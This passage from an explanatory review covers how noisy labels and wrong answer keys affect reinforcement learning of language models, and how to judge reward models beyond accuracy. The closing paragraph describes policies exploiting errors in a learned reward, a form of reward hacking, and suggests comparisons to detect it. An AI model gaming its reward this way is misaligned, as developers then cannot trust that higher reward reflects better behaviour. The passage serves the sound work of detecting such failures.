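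After removing the correct answers, Zhu and Kang trained a mathematics model on wrong answers only. It scored 8% to 10% lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting the answer in the required format. Smaller shares of wrong answers also lowered the score, and the drop grew steadily from 1.5% with a tenth of the answers wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The drop at 10% noise could by itself be chance, since a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but the steady decline is harder to explain by chance.

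Errors made by people had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 were wrong. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% higher than models trained on the originals.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper, is more optimistic. It considers J, the chance that the checker accepts a right answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Noise mainly slows learning when J is above zero, but wrong answers come to dominate when J is below zero. If a checker reverses its verdicts at random with probability e, J is 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which uniform flips shrink the signal in comparisons. The turning point is therefore again a flip rate of one half.

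Both results can be right, because the errors are of different kinds. A checker that errs at random usually accepts a correct answer, so its mistakes average out over many attempts. If the stored answer is wrong, the checker always rejects the correct answer and always accepts the same wrong one. J is then negative for that question, even if its average over the dataset is well above zero. The policy can still learn from the other questions, but more attempts at this one only reinforce the mistake. A wrong stored answer is similar to an error shared by crowd workers.

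This also explains why a correction for known noise rates failed in Zhu and Kang's tests, even though they gave it the true rates. The correction assumes that every question has the same chance of a wrong reward. When half the stored answers were wrong, neither this correction nor four other improved algorithms consistently beat the basic one, and all of them remained 3.1% to 7.3% below training on correct answers.

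The finding that no noise level is harmless doesn't transfer directly to crowd comparisons. A reward model learns from many labels, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one, whereas nothing outweighs a mistake in an answer key. The wrong mathematics answers also came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, which made them unusually easy for it to reproduce, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on correct answers. Comparisons can have the same problem if a language model labels its own answers, but crowd workers' mistakes don't come from the policy.

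The studies also measure different things. Zhu and Kang test whether noise reduces performance at all, while the tests of noisy preference labels on text mostly measure whether training still improves the policy. A policy can improve on its starting point and still be worse than one trained on clean labels. Zhu and Kang limit their conclusions to tasks with definite answers and leave open-ended tasks to future work.

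### What to measure besides accuracy

No accuracy threshold holds across these tasks, and none separated success from failure in the 2019 Atari games. Tien and colleagues' rewards failed at 93% to 98% accuracy, and the 50% limit applies only when labels are flipped uniformly at random. A threshold could still be useful within one project if the task, workers and training method stay the same and earlier policies show what accuracy was enough.

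A reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality better when the test resembles the policy's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared the policies' quality with the reward models' accuracy on two benchmarks. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Wen and colleagues also found that rewriting the test prompts weakened the link between accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning.

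It is less clear whether the test answers must come from the policy itself. Razin and colleagues found that policies learned poorly from reward models with low accuracy on the policy's own answers, however accurate those models were on other answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, switching to the policy's own answers raised one measure of correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling. Wen and colleagues trained their policies without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the starting model's answers may soon have stopped being representative of the policy's. That would be a reason to refresh the test answers during training.

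Wen and colleagues found a clear benefit from testing several answers per prompt instead of two, even with the same annotation budget. A buyer with a fixed number of test labels should therefore rank more answers to fewer prompts. The buyer can also calculate the reward variance without labels by scoring a sample of the policy's answers. However, high variance is useful only if the reward is reasonably accurate.

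The most direct way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it briefly. Tien and colleagues compared each trained policy with one known to be good, and the learned reward scored the bad policy higher every time. A developer without a true reward can make a similar comparison using a few good recordings or carefully written answers. If the reward model scores the new policy's behaviour above these examples but people prefer the examples, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the reward. People's labels for those comparisons are then the most useful ones to add to the training data.
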